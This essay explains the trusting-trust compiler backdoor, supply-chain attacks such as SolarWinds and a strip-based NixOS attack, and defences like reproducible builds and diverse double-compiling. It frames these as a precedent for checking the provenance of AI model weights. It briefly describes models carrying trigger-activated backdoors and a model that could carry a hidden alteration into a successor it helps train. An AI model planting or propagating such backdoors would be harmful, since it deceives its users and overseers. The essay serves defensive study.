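# The trusting-trust compiler attack and reproducible builds as precedent for the provenance of AI models

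## Source code, binaries and trained weights

The trusting-trust attack hides a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns the code people write into code a machine can run. The backdoor appears nowhere in the source code, and it copies itself into each later version of the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the attack famous in a 1984 lecture. Software engineers have since developed several defences. Most work by building the same program more than once, in independent ways, and checking that the results match.

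Trained neural networks raise a similar worry. The numbers inside a network determine what it does, but nobody can read them like code, and most users of a published model download them from whoever trained it. We need some vocabulary from both fields to answer whether the compiler defences would work for networks too.

### From source code to binary

Source code is the text of a program in a language that people can read, such as C or Python. A processor cannot run C as it stands. A compiler translates the text into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the processor can execute directly. (Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, prefers "executable", on the grounds that everything in a computer is binary, but "binary" is the common word.)

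Most people never compile software themselves and usually receive it as a binary. The Reproducible Builds project, which promotes repeatable compilation, points out that they then cannot confirm that the binary matches the published source. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, describe several ways the build can be compromised. A Linux distributor might compile sound code on compromised servers, an engineer might give in to coercion, or an intruder might have access to a developer's computer. Someone reading the source would not notice any of these problems.

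A compiler is a program, so it has its own source code and binary. Its source is often written in the language it compiles. "The C compiler is written in C", as Thompson put it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers make a new version by running the old version's binary on the new source. The first compiler for a language has no earlier version, so it has to be made another way. Niklaus Wirth reported that he wrote the first Pascal compiler in Fortran. At MIT in 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp and ran it in an interpreter, which executes source code without compiling it first, until the compiler could compile its own source.

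From then on, an older binary translates the source into each new one, so reading a compiler's source is not quite enough to know what the compiler does. Wheeler notes that recompiling the source oneself and comparing the result fails as a check if one's own compiler is already corrupt.

### From data to weights

Weights are the numbers, often billions, that training produces and that determine what a neural network does. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small example of training, microgpt, a 200-line Python file that trains a miniature language model to invent first names. It contains the whole algorithm behind much larger models. "Everything else is just efficiency", Karpathy writes in *microgpt*.

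The data are 32,033 names, one to a line (emma, olivia, ava), as Tauber shows in *MicroGPT Visualized*. The training program first sets the random seed to 42, as shown in ashish01's annotated listing, *microgpt.py*. The seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, so it fixes every "random" choice in the run. The program uses that generator to shuffle the names and draw random initial weights. It then repeats the same steps for one name at a time. It computes the probability that the network assigns to each possible next character, then calculates the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the character that actually comes next. There are 27 possible characters (26 letters and a marker for the edge of a name), so a network that spreads probability evenly has a loss of ln 27, about 3.3. The program next calculates the gradient, which is how fast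 the loss would rise if each weight rose a little, and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. The simplest form of this rule is *w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and *η* the step size. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.498. (The file uses Adam, which also adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients.) The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) reports 4,192 weights, 1,000 updates with one name each, and a loss that ends near 2.37, roughly the loss from choosing evenly among 11 characters instead of 27. The program then stops, and the 4,192 numbers it has reached are the final weights.

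The whole process from data to final weights is called a training run. A thousand updates use only about 3 percent of the names, and the seeded shuffle decides which ones. If the seed is changed from 42 to 43, the run starts from different weights, trains on different names and ends with different numbers, even though the data and the rest of the program are the same. Ordinary software builds have a mild form of this problem, and Lamb and Zacchiroli recommend fixing the seed there too. For a large model trained on many chips, a fixed seed may not be enough because of the hardware and the order of arithmetic.

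Binaries and weights can both carry a backdoor, which is deliberately planted behaviour that appears only on a trigger its maker knows. Thompson's example was the Unix login program, altered to accept either a user's real password or a particular password that Thompson knew. Such a program works correctly for everyone who does not type the hidden password, so Wheeler thinks ordinary testing is very unlikely to expose it. If the hidden password is eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tries a million of them has about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it. Similarly, a model with a backdoor might write sound code for every request except those that contain a certain odd phrase.

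### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some different files must share a hash because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding such a pair for SHA-256 is so hard that engineers treat equal hashes as proof of equal files. Comparing hashes is the usual way to check that two builds are identical bit for bit, according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*.

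A matching hash shows only that two files are identical. It does not show how either file was made or what it does when run, so two copies of a backdoored login program also have matching hashes.

A hash check also depends on where the expected hash came from. If it sits on the same website as the file, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace both. A digital signature addresses this by tying the file to a key. The maker keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but can't use the key to forge a new signature. A valid signature therefore means that someone in control of the private key signed exactly these bytes.

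People can sign statements as well as files. In an example from Lamb and Zacchiroli, Alice signs a claim that she built source X in environment Y and got a package with checksum (hash) K. The signed claim is more informative than a signature on the package alone because it ties the package to a source. Bob can be certain that Alice made the claim, but he still has to decide whether to believe her.

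Hashing and signing work on any string of bytes, so they work on a file of weights as they do on any other file.

### Three questions about a file

Somebody who has downloaded a binary, or a set of weights, might want to know three different things:

1. Is this the file the maker released?
2. Does it correspond to its stated source?
3. Is that source harmless?

Hashes and signatures let users check that an artifact is the one its publisher released. Correspondence is the property that an artifact is exactly what its stated source and build process produce. Wheeler defines it slightly differently, in terms of behaviour. In his definition, a binary corresponds to its source if, on a machine that works properly, it always behaves as the source specifies. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike on every input, but a computer can quickly check whether two files are identical,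 so in practice engineers rebuild the program and compare bits. To judge whether the program is harmless, reviewers have to read and understand the source.

People often fail to distinguish whether a file came from its maker, whether it corresponds to its source, and whether the program is correct. Wiedemann (2019), in *What is the goal of reproducible builds?*, gives the example of a program that prints "2+2=5". Suppose the published source prints "2+2=4", but an intruder on the maker's build server changes the line just before compilation. The maker then signs and posts a binary that prints "2+2=5". The signature is valid and the user has the maker's file, but the file does not correspond to the published source. Now suppose that there was no intruder and the maker wrote "2+2=5" in the source. Anybody who compiles that source the same way will get the maker's binary, bit for bit, but the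 program is still wrong. Wiedemann's point was that reproducible builds were never meant to catch faults of this kind.

A similar swap happened in 2020 at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software manages computer networks. Malware on the company's build system waited for Orion to start compiling, then replaced one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with backdoor code, SC Media reported. The result was then signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate, according to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Google Cloud dates the signed updates to March through May 2020 and found them on SolarWinds' own download site. Customers who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the update came from SolarWinds, and even a review of the company's real source code would have missed the backdoor because it was never in that code.

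A review of the source is therefore worth little without evidence that the source corresponds to what runs, since the reviewers may have read something else. Establishing that correspondence is worth something even if nobody reviews the source, but less than it sounds. Lamb and Zacchiroli say that most users do not audit source code and simply trust its developers. People who do audit it can miss things, including what Wheeler calls "maliciously misleading code", which is written to look innocent while it does harm. Still, careful reading works to some extent. Wheeler credits the OpenBSD operating system's excellent security record to a team that regularly searches its source for security holes.

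For a trained model, the questions are whether these are the weights the developer released, whether the stated data and training program produced them, and whether anything in that data or program would make the model behave harmfully.

### A provisional mapping

All this assumes that a model has something like source code and something like a compiler. Willison (2022) quotes Karpathy's description of "Software 2.0", in which the dataset and the network design together are the source code, training is compilation, and the finished network is the binary. The following table uses this analogy with a few adjustments.

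| Software | Trained model | An early doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Data plus training program | People can review a program line by line, but hardly a training set of billions of documents |
| Compiler | Training stack: the training program, libraries, compilers, drivers and chips that turn data into weights | The same inputs may not give the same weights twice |
| Binary | Weights | Analysts know what each machine instruction does, but a single weight means little alone |

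The comparison is inexact in places. The training program appears in two rows because people write it and can read it, like source code, but it also does the translating. The network's design is hard to classify too. Karpathy counts it as source, while Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares it to the processor on which a binary runs. Olah, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, takes the similarity between weights and binaries seriously. A weight describes how one part of the network affects another, so only someone who knows what both parts represent can understand it. Analysts have a similar problem when they reverse-engineer a binary without its variable names. Olah expects networks to be at least as hard to reverse-engineer as a large, complicated program.

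Olah disagrees with Karpathy about the top row, though. In ordinary engineering, programmers write source code to meet a goal, then compile it into a binary. With neural networks, training goes straight from an objective to the weights, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle", Olah says in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. On this view, the training data are not a readable account of what the model will do, and his field is trying to recover such an account from the weights.

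The disagreement matters more for judging whether the source is harmless than for checking that the weights correspond to it. Someone who has the data and the training program can check correspondence without understanding the data, provided they can repeat the run and get the same weights. Judging harmlessness requires understanding the source, so Olah's objection applies there. The mapping is therefore provisional, and each row needs to be tested separately for correspondence and for harmlessness.

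## The compiler backdoor that copies itself

The idea of a self-copying compiler backdoor is almost ten years older than Thompson's lecture. In 1974 the US Air Force published a security evaluation of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer and was then the most secure on the market. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, who carried out the evaluation, looked for flaws in Multics and also planted hidden changes to see whether anybody would catch them. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that they put one on the development machine at MIT, and that Honeywell, which sold Multics, went on to deliver it to the Pentagon. The change lacked one instruction it needed to do any harm. It was discovered during an audit at General Motors, about a year after the report appeared, because it returned an odd error.

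The planted changes were in the binaries, so recompiling Multics from source would have removed them. The evaluation suggested doing this, and the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code for that purpose. But Karger and Schell also saw that an attacker could get around this by altering the compiler for PL/I, the language Multics was written in. The altered compiler could add a backdoor whenever it compiled part of the operating system. It could also recognise when it was compiling itself, and copy the alteration into the new compiler.

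Karger and Schell only described this possibility. Thompson read their report and built such a backdoor for Unix. By the time of his lecture he couldn't find the report, so he credited an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

### Thompson's three steps

Thompson gave the lecture in October 1983, when he received the Turing Award, and it appeared in print in August 1984. He built the attack from three pieces, and the first two are harmless.

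The first piece is a program that prints its own source code. This sounds impossible at first, because a program that prints a text has to contain the text, and the instruction to print it is part of the text too. The trick is to store the text once and use it twice. Here is a version in English:

> Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

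Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line, including the quotation marks. Thompson's example in C works the same way. It stores most of its own code as a list of characters, which it prints first as numbers and then as text. He pointed out two properties of such a program that he would need later. Another program can easily write it, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest. In his example, the extra material is only a comment.

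The second piece is a compiler that retains a fact missing from its source. C programmers write \n in text for a new line. The computer stores a new line as the number 10, so the compiler has to turn \n into 10. But the rule in the C compiler's source amounts to "when you see \n, produce \n", and doesn't contain the 10. This circular rule works because the binary that compiles the source already contains the 10 and puts it into the next binary.

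Thompson uses another character, the vertical tab, to show how the number first gets into the compiler. C programmers write this character as \v, and the computer stores it as 11. A compiler that doesn't yet support \v will reject any source that uses it, including its own. So the programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the new binary. That binary supports \v, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. The source no longer contains the 11, but every later compiler will still translate \v into 11.

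The third piece does the same with a backdoor in place of a number. Thompson made two insertions in the compiler:

1. When the compiler recognises the source of the Unix login program, it adds the hidden password.
2. When the compiler recognises its own source, it adds both insertions to the new compiler.

With the first insertion alone, the malicious code would have to stay in the compiler's source, where Thompson thought even a casual reader would become suspicious. Anyone could remove it by deleting it from the source and recompiling. The second insertion solves this problem for the attacker. It relies on the self-printing program because the compiler has to write out a complete copy of the added code, including the part that does the writing.

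The table follows the compiler through four generations.

| Compiler | Source it came from | Compiled by | What the binary does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean | An earlier clean compiler | Compiles everything correctly |
| 1 | Contains both insertions | Compiler 0 | Adds the backdoor to login, and both insertions to any new compiler |
| 2 | Clean | Compiler 1 | The same as compiler 1 |
| 3 | Clean | Compiler 2 | The same as compiler 1 |

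The malicious source has to exist only until compiler 0 has compiled it. The attacker then installs compiler 1 and restores the clean source. A reviewer who reads the source of compiler 2 or 3 will find nothing wrong, because that source is clean. The login program's source is also clean throughout, but compilers 1, 2 and 3 all turn it into a program with a backdoor. Recompiling everything, the remedy from 1974, now preserves the backdoor.

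### Running the original code

For decades people knew the attack only from the lecture and from stories. In March 2023 Thompson told a Linux conference that he still had the code and had been waiting since the paper for somebody to ask for it. Russ Cox, who worked with him on the Go language, saw a recording and asked. Cox published the code with notes in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) and ran it on an emulated Unix system of the period.

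The whole attack is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It checks each line of source text as the compiler reads it. Cox was surprised by how small and simple it was, because he had imagined that it would search some internal representation deep inside the compiler. The code recognizes the login program by one particular line and adds the backdoor to the end of that line. It recognizes the compiler by three other lines in the right order. Programmers could ask to see the text after the compiler's first stage, where the added lines would have been visible, so Thompson made the code add nothing in that case.

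Cox built a clean compiler of 10,724 bytes and a backdoored one of 12,918 bytes, about a fifth larger. He then used each to compile the same clean compiler source, and each produced a compiler of its own size. The first two generations of the backdoored compiler differed in six bytes, but only because each binary contained the name of its source file. The third generation was identical to the second. Cox installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt it and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

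A size difference of a fifth is easy to see with a clean binary to compare against. Someone who has only the source and the backdoored compiler doesn't know how large the binary should be, and rebuilding it gives the same 12,918 bytes.

The two files Thompson kept have modification times of 19 June 1975. The code does not work on the Unix release of June 1974, so he must have written it between those dates. Cox thinks early 1975 is likely. Cox also wrote a modern version for the Go compiler. It makes a program that should print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead. In a thesis, Skrimstad demonstrated a self-copying attack on the same compiler.

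### Did anyone notice?

Thompson tried the backdoor on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group, who ran their own Unix systems at another Bell Labs site. At the time, Dennis Ritchie kept adding features to C and then using them in the compiler itself, so last month's compiler often could not compile the new one. Other groups had to fetch the compiler binary along with the source. John Mashey, who worked at PWB, remarked that this had "helped the trap considerably".

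The people involved disagree about what happened next. Ritchie (1982) described the attack in *Joy of reproduction*, posted to an online discussion group almost a year before Thompson's lecture. He says it lasted for several months, until someone happened to copy a binary from another system, but he doesn't say that anyone had found it.

Mashey replied the same day that his group had. Unix binaries carried a list of their functions' names, and the compiler's list included one that was not in the source. Plotnick (1983) reprinted both messages in *Need trojan horse info*. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018), Mashey said he thought his officemate had spotted the name, and that he himself had then gone onto Thompson's machine and found the code there. Linderman (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, remembered that a colleague, Larry Wehr, had listed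 the names, possibly because the compiler had been growing.

In Thompson's own version, a bug in his code made the compiler one byte larger each time it compiled itself. Thompson (2021) wrote in the same discussion that PWB noticed and "played with it" until they broke the self-copying part. He was not sure they ever realised what was going on. Two years later, at the Linux conference, he was more definite, saying that he had tracked whether they found it and that they hadn't.

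Mashey's account seems the most likely. He was in the group, he first wrote it down only about seven years after the event, and Linderman remembers the same clue. Thompson could have known that the copying had stopped without knowing what PWB had worked out. Still, Mashey's memory has moved a little too. In 1982 he said that he had read *The Shockwave Rider*, a novel with an unkillable self-copying program in it, several weeks before the backdoor turned up. By 2018 this had become less than a week. The two clues are also compatible, since a compiler that kept growing would have been a good reason to look at the list of names. (Cox adds that the file can't have grown by exactly one byte each time, because Unix rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes. It would have grown by two bytes every second time.)

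Whichever version is right, PWB had the source and learned nothing from it. The group was lucky that Thompson had made two mistakes that showed in the binary. The size bug is absent from the code he kept. Mashey thought his group would never have found the backdoor if Thompson had bothered to avoid a separate function. Even after they found it, Mashey doubted that anyone would have understood what had happened if Thompson hadn't left the code on his machine.

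There were rumours that the backdoor got out of Bell Labs. In one, a doctored login program reached the research company BBN, where somebody used it to log in as "kt". Cox rejects this story because Thompson told him it was impossible and because the backdoor accepts the extra password only for accounts that already exist. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (micahkepe, 2025) reproduces a 2011 email in which Thompson wrote that he built the compiler but did not distribute it. Ritchie promised the same in 1982, though he admitted to "considerable temptation", as the National Security Agency was then acquiring Unix.

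### The same attack without a compiler

At the end of the lecture, Thompson said that he could have used any program that handles other programs instead of the C compiler, and that the lower the program's level, the harder the backdoor would be to detect. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, carried out a complete attack of this kind with a tool called strip.

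Strip is a program that deletes information a finished binary does not need in order to run, such as the list of function names that gave Thompson away. It never reads or writes source code. But in NixOS, a version of Linux that builds its packages from exact recipes, strip runs by default on the binaries of every package after compilation, so it could change nearly all of them.

NixOS also needs existing tools to build its own. It starts from a bootstrap seed, a set of about twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler and strip, and builds everything else from them. In the experiment, the attacker can replace one program in the seed but can't change any source code or recipe. This might happen if an intruder broke into the machine that produces the seed, or persuaded the maintainers to accept a new seed.

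Malka and colleagues give three conditions that a tool has to meet before it can carry a backdoor from one copy of itself to the next:

1. The build uses a ready-made copy of the tool before building the tool from source.
2. An earlier copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
3. The new copy goes on to do the same job in later builds.

Thompson's compiler fits this pattern too, if producing a new binary counts as modifying it. The pattern doesn't depend on programming languages, and a model that helps train its successor might meet some version of the three conditions.

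Strip meets these conditions. Suppose the tampered copy in the seed is strip 0. The build compiles a clean strip 1 from clean source, then runs strip 0 on it to remove unneeded data, and strip 0 adds the backdoor. A later stage compiles strip 2 from clean source and runs strip 1 on it, which adds the backdoor again. By the end, NixOS has a complete set of tools built from source that no longer refer to the seed, but its copy of strip still has the backdoor.

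The added code runs whenever an infected program starts, then lets the program continue as usual. If the program is called strip, the code also copies itself into the files strip is processing. Otherwise it does whatever the attacker wants. In the experiment it only printed "You've been pwned!", and it printed nothing during builds so that it wouldn't disrupt any tests.

Thompson's code had to recognise particular lines of source, so a programmer who reworded one of them for an unrelated reason could have stopped the backdoor from spreading without knowing it was there. The strip attack ignores the source, so such changes do not affect it. It also infected programs written in several languages, including C, Rust, Go and Lua, whereas an altered C compiler can infect only programs written in the languages it compiles.

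The researchers used the tampered seed to successfully build all 1,199 package outputs in the NixOS graphical installer. The installer has 3,799 programs that a user can start, and 3,791 of them can be run from the command line. All but one of those 3,791 printed the message. The exception was the web browser Firefox, because its recipe turns strip off.

They then ran NixOS's functional tests for the installer, which start a full virtual machine and imitate a user who opens graphical programs or installs the system from scratch. Every test passed. This is good evidence that the added code does not interfere with ordinary use, although printing a line of text is about the mildest thing such code could do. A backdoor that stole passwords in the background would have more opportunities to break something, but it would not have to be active in 3,790 programs. Malka and colleagues point out that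 an attacker could leave the backdoor dormant everywhere except in strip, and wait years for the one program they wanted to attack.

The prototype works on only one type of processor and skips shared libraries (files of code that many programs use) and some less common kinds of executable. The researchers regard the restrictions on file types as shortcuts that a more careful attacker could remove, which is plausible. The prototype was easy to spot because the researchers wanted to count infections, so they gave the added section an obvious name and made it signal its presence. They followed just one bootstrap of one Linux distribution. Other distributions build their tools in a different order and may not run strip by default. Whether the attack would work on another distribution depends on whether its build meets the three conditions.

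The researchers checked almost forty tools that the standard NixOS build calls directly. Besides strip, only patchelf clearly meets all three conditions, since it adjusts finished programs so that they can find their libraries. The copying tools install and cp might also qualify, because they handle new binaries on the way to their final location. Most of the rest do not change finished programs in normal use. For example, make runs build commands and tar unpacks archives.

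The choice of tool also affects the defences. Rebuilding with a second, independent compiler would expose Thompson's backdoor, but it can miss this one if the same `strip` program processes both results. A rebuild from the same tampered seed would also miss the backdoor and reproduce it exactly.

### Two attacks in the wild

Criminals and pranksters have also attacked software through the tools that build it. Skrimstad discusses two cases, Induc and XcodeGhost.

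In 2009, security companies discovered Induc, a virus that attacked Delphi, a programming language with its own development tools. When a developer who had Delphi installed ran an infected program, the virus put its own code into one of Delphi's standard library files, according to iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language*. Every program the developer compiled from then on contained the virus and could infect the next developer who ran it. By 19 August, the security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs, according to eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs*. Some were popular downloads, such as the chat program QIP.

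Securelist found that the original Induc did nothing except spread. Sophos's Graham Cluley wondered whether somebody had written it to prove a point and then lost control of it. Later versions were more elaborate. Virus Bulletin's *Win32/Induc.C* (2011) describes one that added 52,736 bytes to each program, about four times the size of Thompson's entire backdoored compiler.

XcodeGhost, discovered in 2015, was a doctored copy of Xcode, the toolkit developers use to write iPhone apps. Developers in China downloaded it from unofficial sites, and it added hidden code to the apps they built. The apps reached users through Apple's App Store. But infected apps did not infect other copies of Xcode, so the attack spread to new developers only when they downloaded the doctored toolkit.

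Induc reproduced itself, but XcodeGhost did not. In both cases, developers compiled clean source code into infected programs, as with Thompson's login program. Thompson's backdoor copied itself when the compiler was used to compile itself. Induc instead reached a new computer only if somebody ran an infected program there, which makes it closer to an ordinary virus that infected a build tool.

XcodeGhost and the SolarWinds malware both did a lot of damage without copying themselves. Cox remarks that "no one needs Ken's backdoor", because there are far easier ways to attack the software that people rely on. The advantage of a self-copying backdoor is that it lasts. The SolarWinds malware had to be on the build system each time the company compiled Orion, but Thompson only had to get his colleagues to install one binary once.

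## Diverse double-compiling

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) can expose a compiler backdoor that survives both source review and recompilation. The checker uses a second, independent compiler to rebuild the suspect compiler from source in two steps, then compares the result with the original bit for bit.

Henry Spencer suggested diverse double-compiling in 1998, in an online post a few sentences long. He never pursued the idea and eventually forgot about it, according to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Other people repeated it online, but there was no public sign that anybody had tried it. In 2004, somebody on the mailing list of GCC, a widely used free compiler, wrote, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it."

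*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), which Wheeler had presented at a conference in 2005, was the first detailed account of the method. It named the method and first demonstrated it, but covered only compilers that compile their own source. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation extended the method to compilers built by a different compiler, added formal proofs, and tested the method on a malicious compiler and on GCC.

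Draper in 1984 and McDermott in 1988 had already proposed using a different compiler to remove a backdoor. This works if the other compiler is clean, but then everybody has to trust that one instead. Wheeler points out that none of the earlier proposers noticed that the rebuilt compiler can be identical to the original. Because of this, people can keep using their normal compiler while somebody else checks it, and an attacker has to corrupt both that compiler and every compiler used to check it.

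### The procedure

The compiler under test is a binary, cA, and sA is the source it supposedly came from. Its parent, cP, is the compiler that supposedly built it, and sP is the parent's source. The parent is often just an earlier version of the same compiler. Finally, cT is the independent compiler, which Wheeler calls the trusted compiler. If c(s, x) stands for the binary that compiler x produces from source s, the two steps are:

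> stage1 = c(sP, cT)
>
> stage2 = c(sA, stage1)

The checker compiles the parent compiler's source with the trusted compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile sA, the source of the compiler under test. Neither step runs the compiler under test (cA) or its parent (cP). If the final output, stage2, is identical to cA, then cA corresponds to sA, provided that certain assumptions hold.

When a compiler is its own parent, sP and sA are the same, and the formula simplifies to stage2 = c(sA, c(sA, cT)). Spencer's posting and the 2005 paper covered only this case.

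Wheeler recommends starting with a regeneration check, which repeats the original build with the original compilers to see if it produces cA again. If it doesn't, the checker is probably missing some detail, such as a compiler option, and DDC would fail for the same reason even if no compiler were corrupted. A corrupted compiler can pass the regeneration check, so passing is no evidence that the compiler is uncorrupted.

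### A toy example

Imagine a language with two letters, in which people can write nothing but compilers. The letter a means "turn each a in the input into 1", and b means "turn each b in the input into 2". The full source of a compiler for this language is therefore ab. The processor has five instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | Turns each a in the input into 1 |
| 2 or 8 | Turns each b in the input into 2 |
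| 9 | Writes a 9 at the end if the input is ab |

The honest compiler is the binary 12. If it compiles its own source, ab, it produces 12 again. The corrupted compiler is 129, and it turns the same source into 129. The backdoor survives although nothing in the source mentions it. (A real backdoor would also do some harm, but copying itself is enough here.)

The trusted compiler comes from somebody else, who happened to prefer instructions 7 and 8, so it turns ab into 78.

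| Step | Honest compiler | Corrupted compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler under test, cA | 12 | 129 |
| Regeneration check, c(sA, cA) | 12 (match) | 129 (match) |
| stage1 = c(sA, cT) | 78 | 78 |
| stage2 = c(sA, stage1) | 12 | 12 |
| Is stage2 the same as cA? | Yes | No |

The binary 78 shares no digits with 12, but it behaves the same way because 7 has the same effect as 1 and 8 the same effect as 2. It therefore turns ab into 12. The 9 in the corrupted compiler could only come from an earlier corrupted binary, and the rebuild never used one.

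DDC can fail if the trusted compiler is corrupt in exactly the same way as the compiler being tested. Suppose the trusted compiler secretly turns ab into 789. Then stage1 turns ab into 129, which matches the corrupted compiler. If the trusted compiler had a different backdoor that led to 126 instead, the results would still differ and the checker would investigate.

DDC works even if the two compilers produce different binaries from the same source. Wheeler lists the opposite belief first among the misconceptions that are especially hard to shake. Two C compilers will almost certainly produce different binaries from a program that prints 2+2, but both binaries have to print 4. The same applies when the program is itself a compiler, whose output is another binary. So stage1 and cP can be different files, as 78 and 12 are, and still give the same output when they compile sA. Wheeler considers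 it an improvement if the trusted compiler produces code for a different type of processor.

### What the proofs show

Wheeler proved three results in formal logic. An automatic prover found the proofs and a separate program checked every step, so we can be very confident that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The proofs do not show that the assumptions are true of a particular compiler.

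The central result is that if cA is identical to stage2, then cA corresponds to sA. The trusted compiler translates sP correctly, so stage1 does what sP specifies. A compiler that does what sP specifies translates sA correctly, so stage2 corresponds to sA.

The test would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed it, so Wheeler also proved that stage2 and cA are always identical in the honest case. In that case, cP and stage1 both correspond to sP, although different compilers produced them. If sP describes a compiler that gives the same output whichever compiler built it, then cP and stage1 must compile sA to the same binary. Compiling sA with cP produces cA, and compiling it with stage1 produces stage2, so the two are identical.

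The honest case requires the parent compiler's executable, cP, to correspond to its source, sP. The remaining proof shows that it does if an older compiler, the "grandparent", correctly compiled sP to produce cP.

The table shows which assumptions the two main results need. The others only define terms such as "compile" and "correspond".

| Assumption | Needed for a match to prove correspondence | Needed for an honest compiler to match |
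|---|---|---|
| cT translates sP correctly | Yes | Yes |
| The checker carried out both steps as described, with trustworthy files, machines and comparison | Yes | Yes |
| sP describes a compiler that translates sA correctly | Yes | No |
| cA really came from compiling sA with cP | No | Yes |
| cP corresponds to sP | No | Yes |
| The compiler that sP describes is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA | No | Yes |

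If stage2 and cA differ, at least one assumption in the right-hand column is false, but the mismatch doesn't show which one. The cause may be a backdoor, a bug, or a wrong option used by the checker. A compiler can fail the check even when it corresponds to its source, for example because somebody added unused data to the end of the file.

Here, a "trusted" compiler is one whose bugs or backdoors, if it has any, don't affect the result of this check. The same applies to the machine and the comparison program. An infected system might return a clean file when someone reads the compiler, but run a different one. Wheeler's remedy is to shut that system down and read the file directly from its disk.

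The trusted compiler, cT, also has to give sP the meaning that its authors relied on, which can go beyond the official definition of the language. For example, C doesn't specify the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. If sP depends on a particular order, cT has to use that order. But cT doesn't need any feature that sP doesn't use, so it can be small and slow. A defender could even write one in secret, so that no attacker would know it existed.

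### Deterministic and portable

A program is deterministic on a given input if the same binary always produces the same output from that input. It is portable, in Wheeler's sense, if the output also stays the same when a different correct compiler builds the program or when the program runs on a different system.

Wheeler's portability condition requires every version of the compiler that sP describes to give the same output when it compiles sA. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "portable", which is that a program runs on many kinds of machine. But the condition applies only to the systems involved in the original build and the check, and it doesn't restrict what the compiler does with programs other than sA.

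Wheeler illustrates the difference between deterministic and portable programs with a C program that reads a whole number, adds one and prints the result. If the input is 5, the program prints 6 whichever correct compiler built it. If the input is 2,147,483,648, versions built by different compilers may print different results, because standard C only guarantees that its ordinary whole numbers can go up to 32,767. If the results differ but each version prints its own result every time it runs, the program is deterministic on that input but not portable.

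DDC needs both determinism and portability because it compares the output of two different binaries, cP and stage1. Determinism only ensures that each binary produces the same output whenever it is given the same input. Similarly, a training program that always produced the same weights on one type of chip, but different weights on another, would be deterministic but not portable.

The parent compiler can make random choices if the user can fix the random seed, as GCC's C++ compiler allows. It can also run several tasks at once in an unpredictable order, as long as the order doesn't affect the output. The output of some Java compilers did vary, because they sorted parts of it by memory address, which changed from run to run.

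The trusted compiler doesn't have to be deterministic or portable. In the toy example, it could choose randomly between 1 and 7, and stage1 would still turn ab into 12.

### tcc, Lisp and GCC

For the 2005 demonstration, Wheeler tested tcc, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC as the trusted compiler. The results did not match at first, and after much effort Wheeler found two causes, neither of which was malicious.

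One was an ordinary bug. To save space, tcc is designed to store numbers between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four, but it miscompiled its own code for recognising these numbers. As a result, a tcc built with tcc sometimes used six-byte instructions where a tcc built with GCC used three-byte instructions with the same effect. Bellard's to-do list already mentioned the problem, but Wheeler learned this only after tracking down the bug.

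The other cause was two stray bytes of padding. tcc stored each "long double", a type of number in C, as 10 bytes of data in a 12-byte space. Its source never set the last two bytes, so they held whatever was already in memory. For the number 0.0, a tcc built with GCC wrote eleven zero bytes and then the byte c9, while a tcc built with tcc wrote twelve zero bytes. Programs normally ignore the padding, but the difference made a bit-for-bit comparison fail. tcc's source therefore did not meet the proofs' requirement that it be deterministic and portable. Wheeler changed the source to avoid both problems, and the results then matched.

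This was a weak security check because GCC had also built the first tcc in the chain. A backdoor for tcc hidden in that copy of GCC could have ended up on both sides of the comparison. Wheeler recommends a trusted compiler with no such connection to the compiler under test. The demonstration mainly showed that the procedure can work on a real compiler and that it detects very small discrepancies.

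A second test used a compiler that was known to be malicious. Goerigk, who studied how to prove compilers correct, had written an honest and a malicious Lisp compiler. Both translated a small factorial program into identical code, and both passed the regeneration check, each reproducing itself from the honest source. They differed only when they compiled a simple login program, which printed "This is the correct login" when compiled by the honest compiler and "This is the incorrect login" when compiled by the malicious one.

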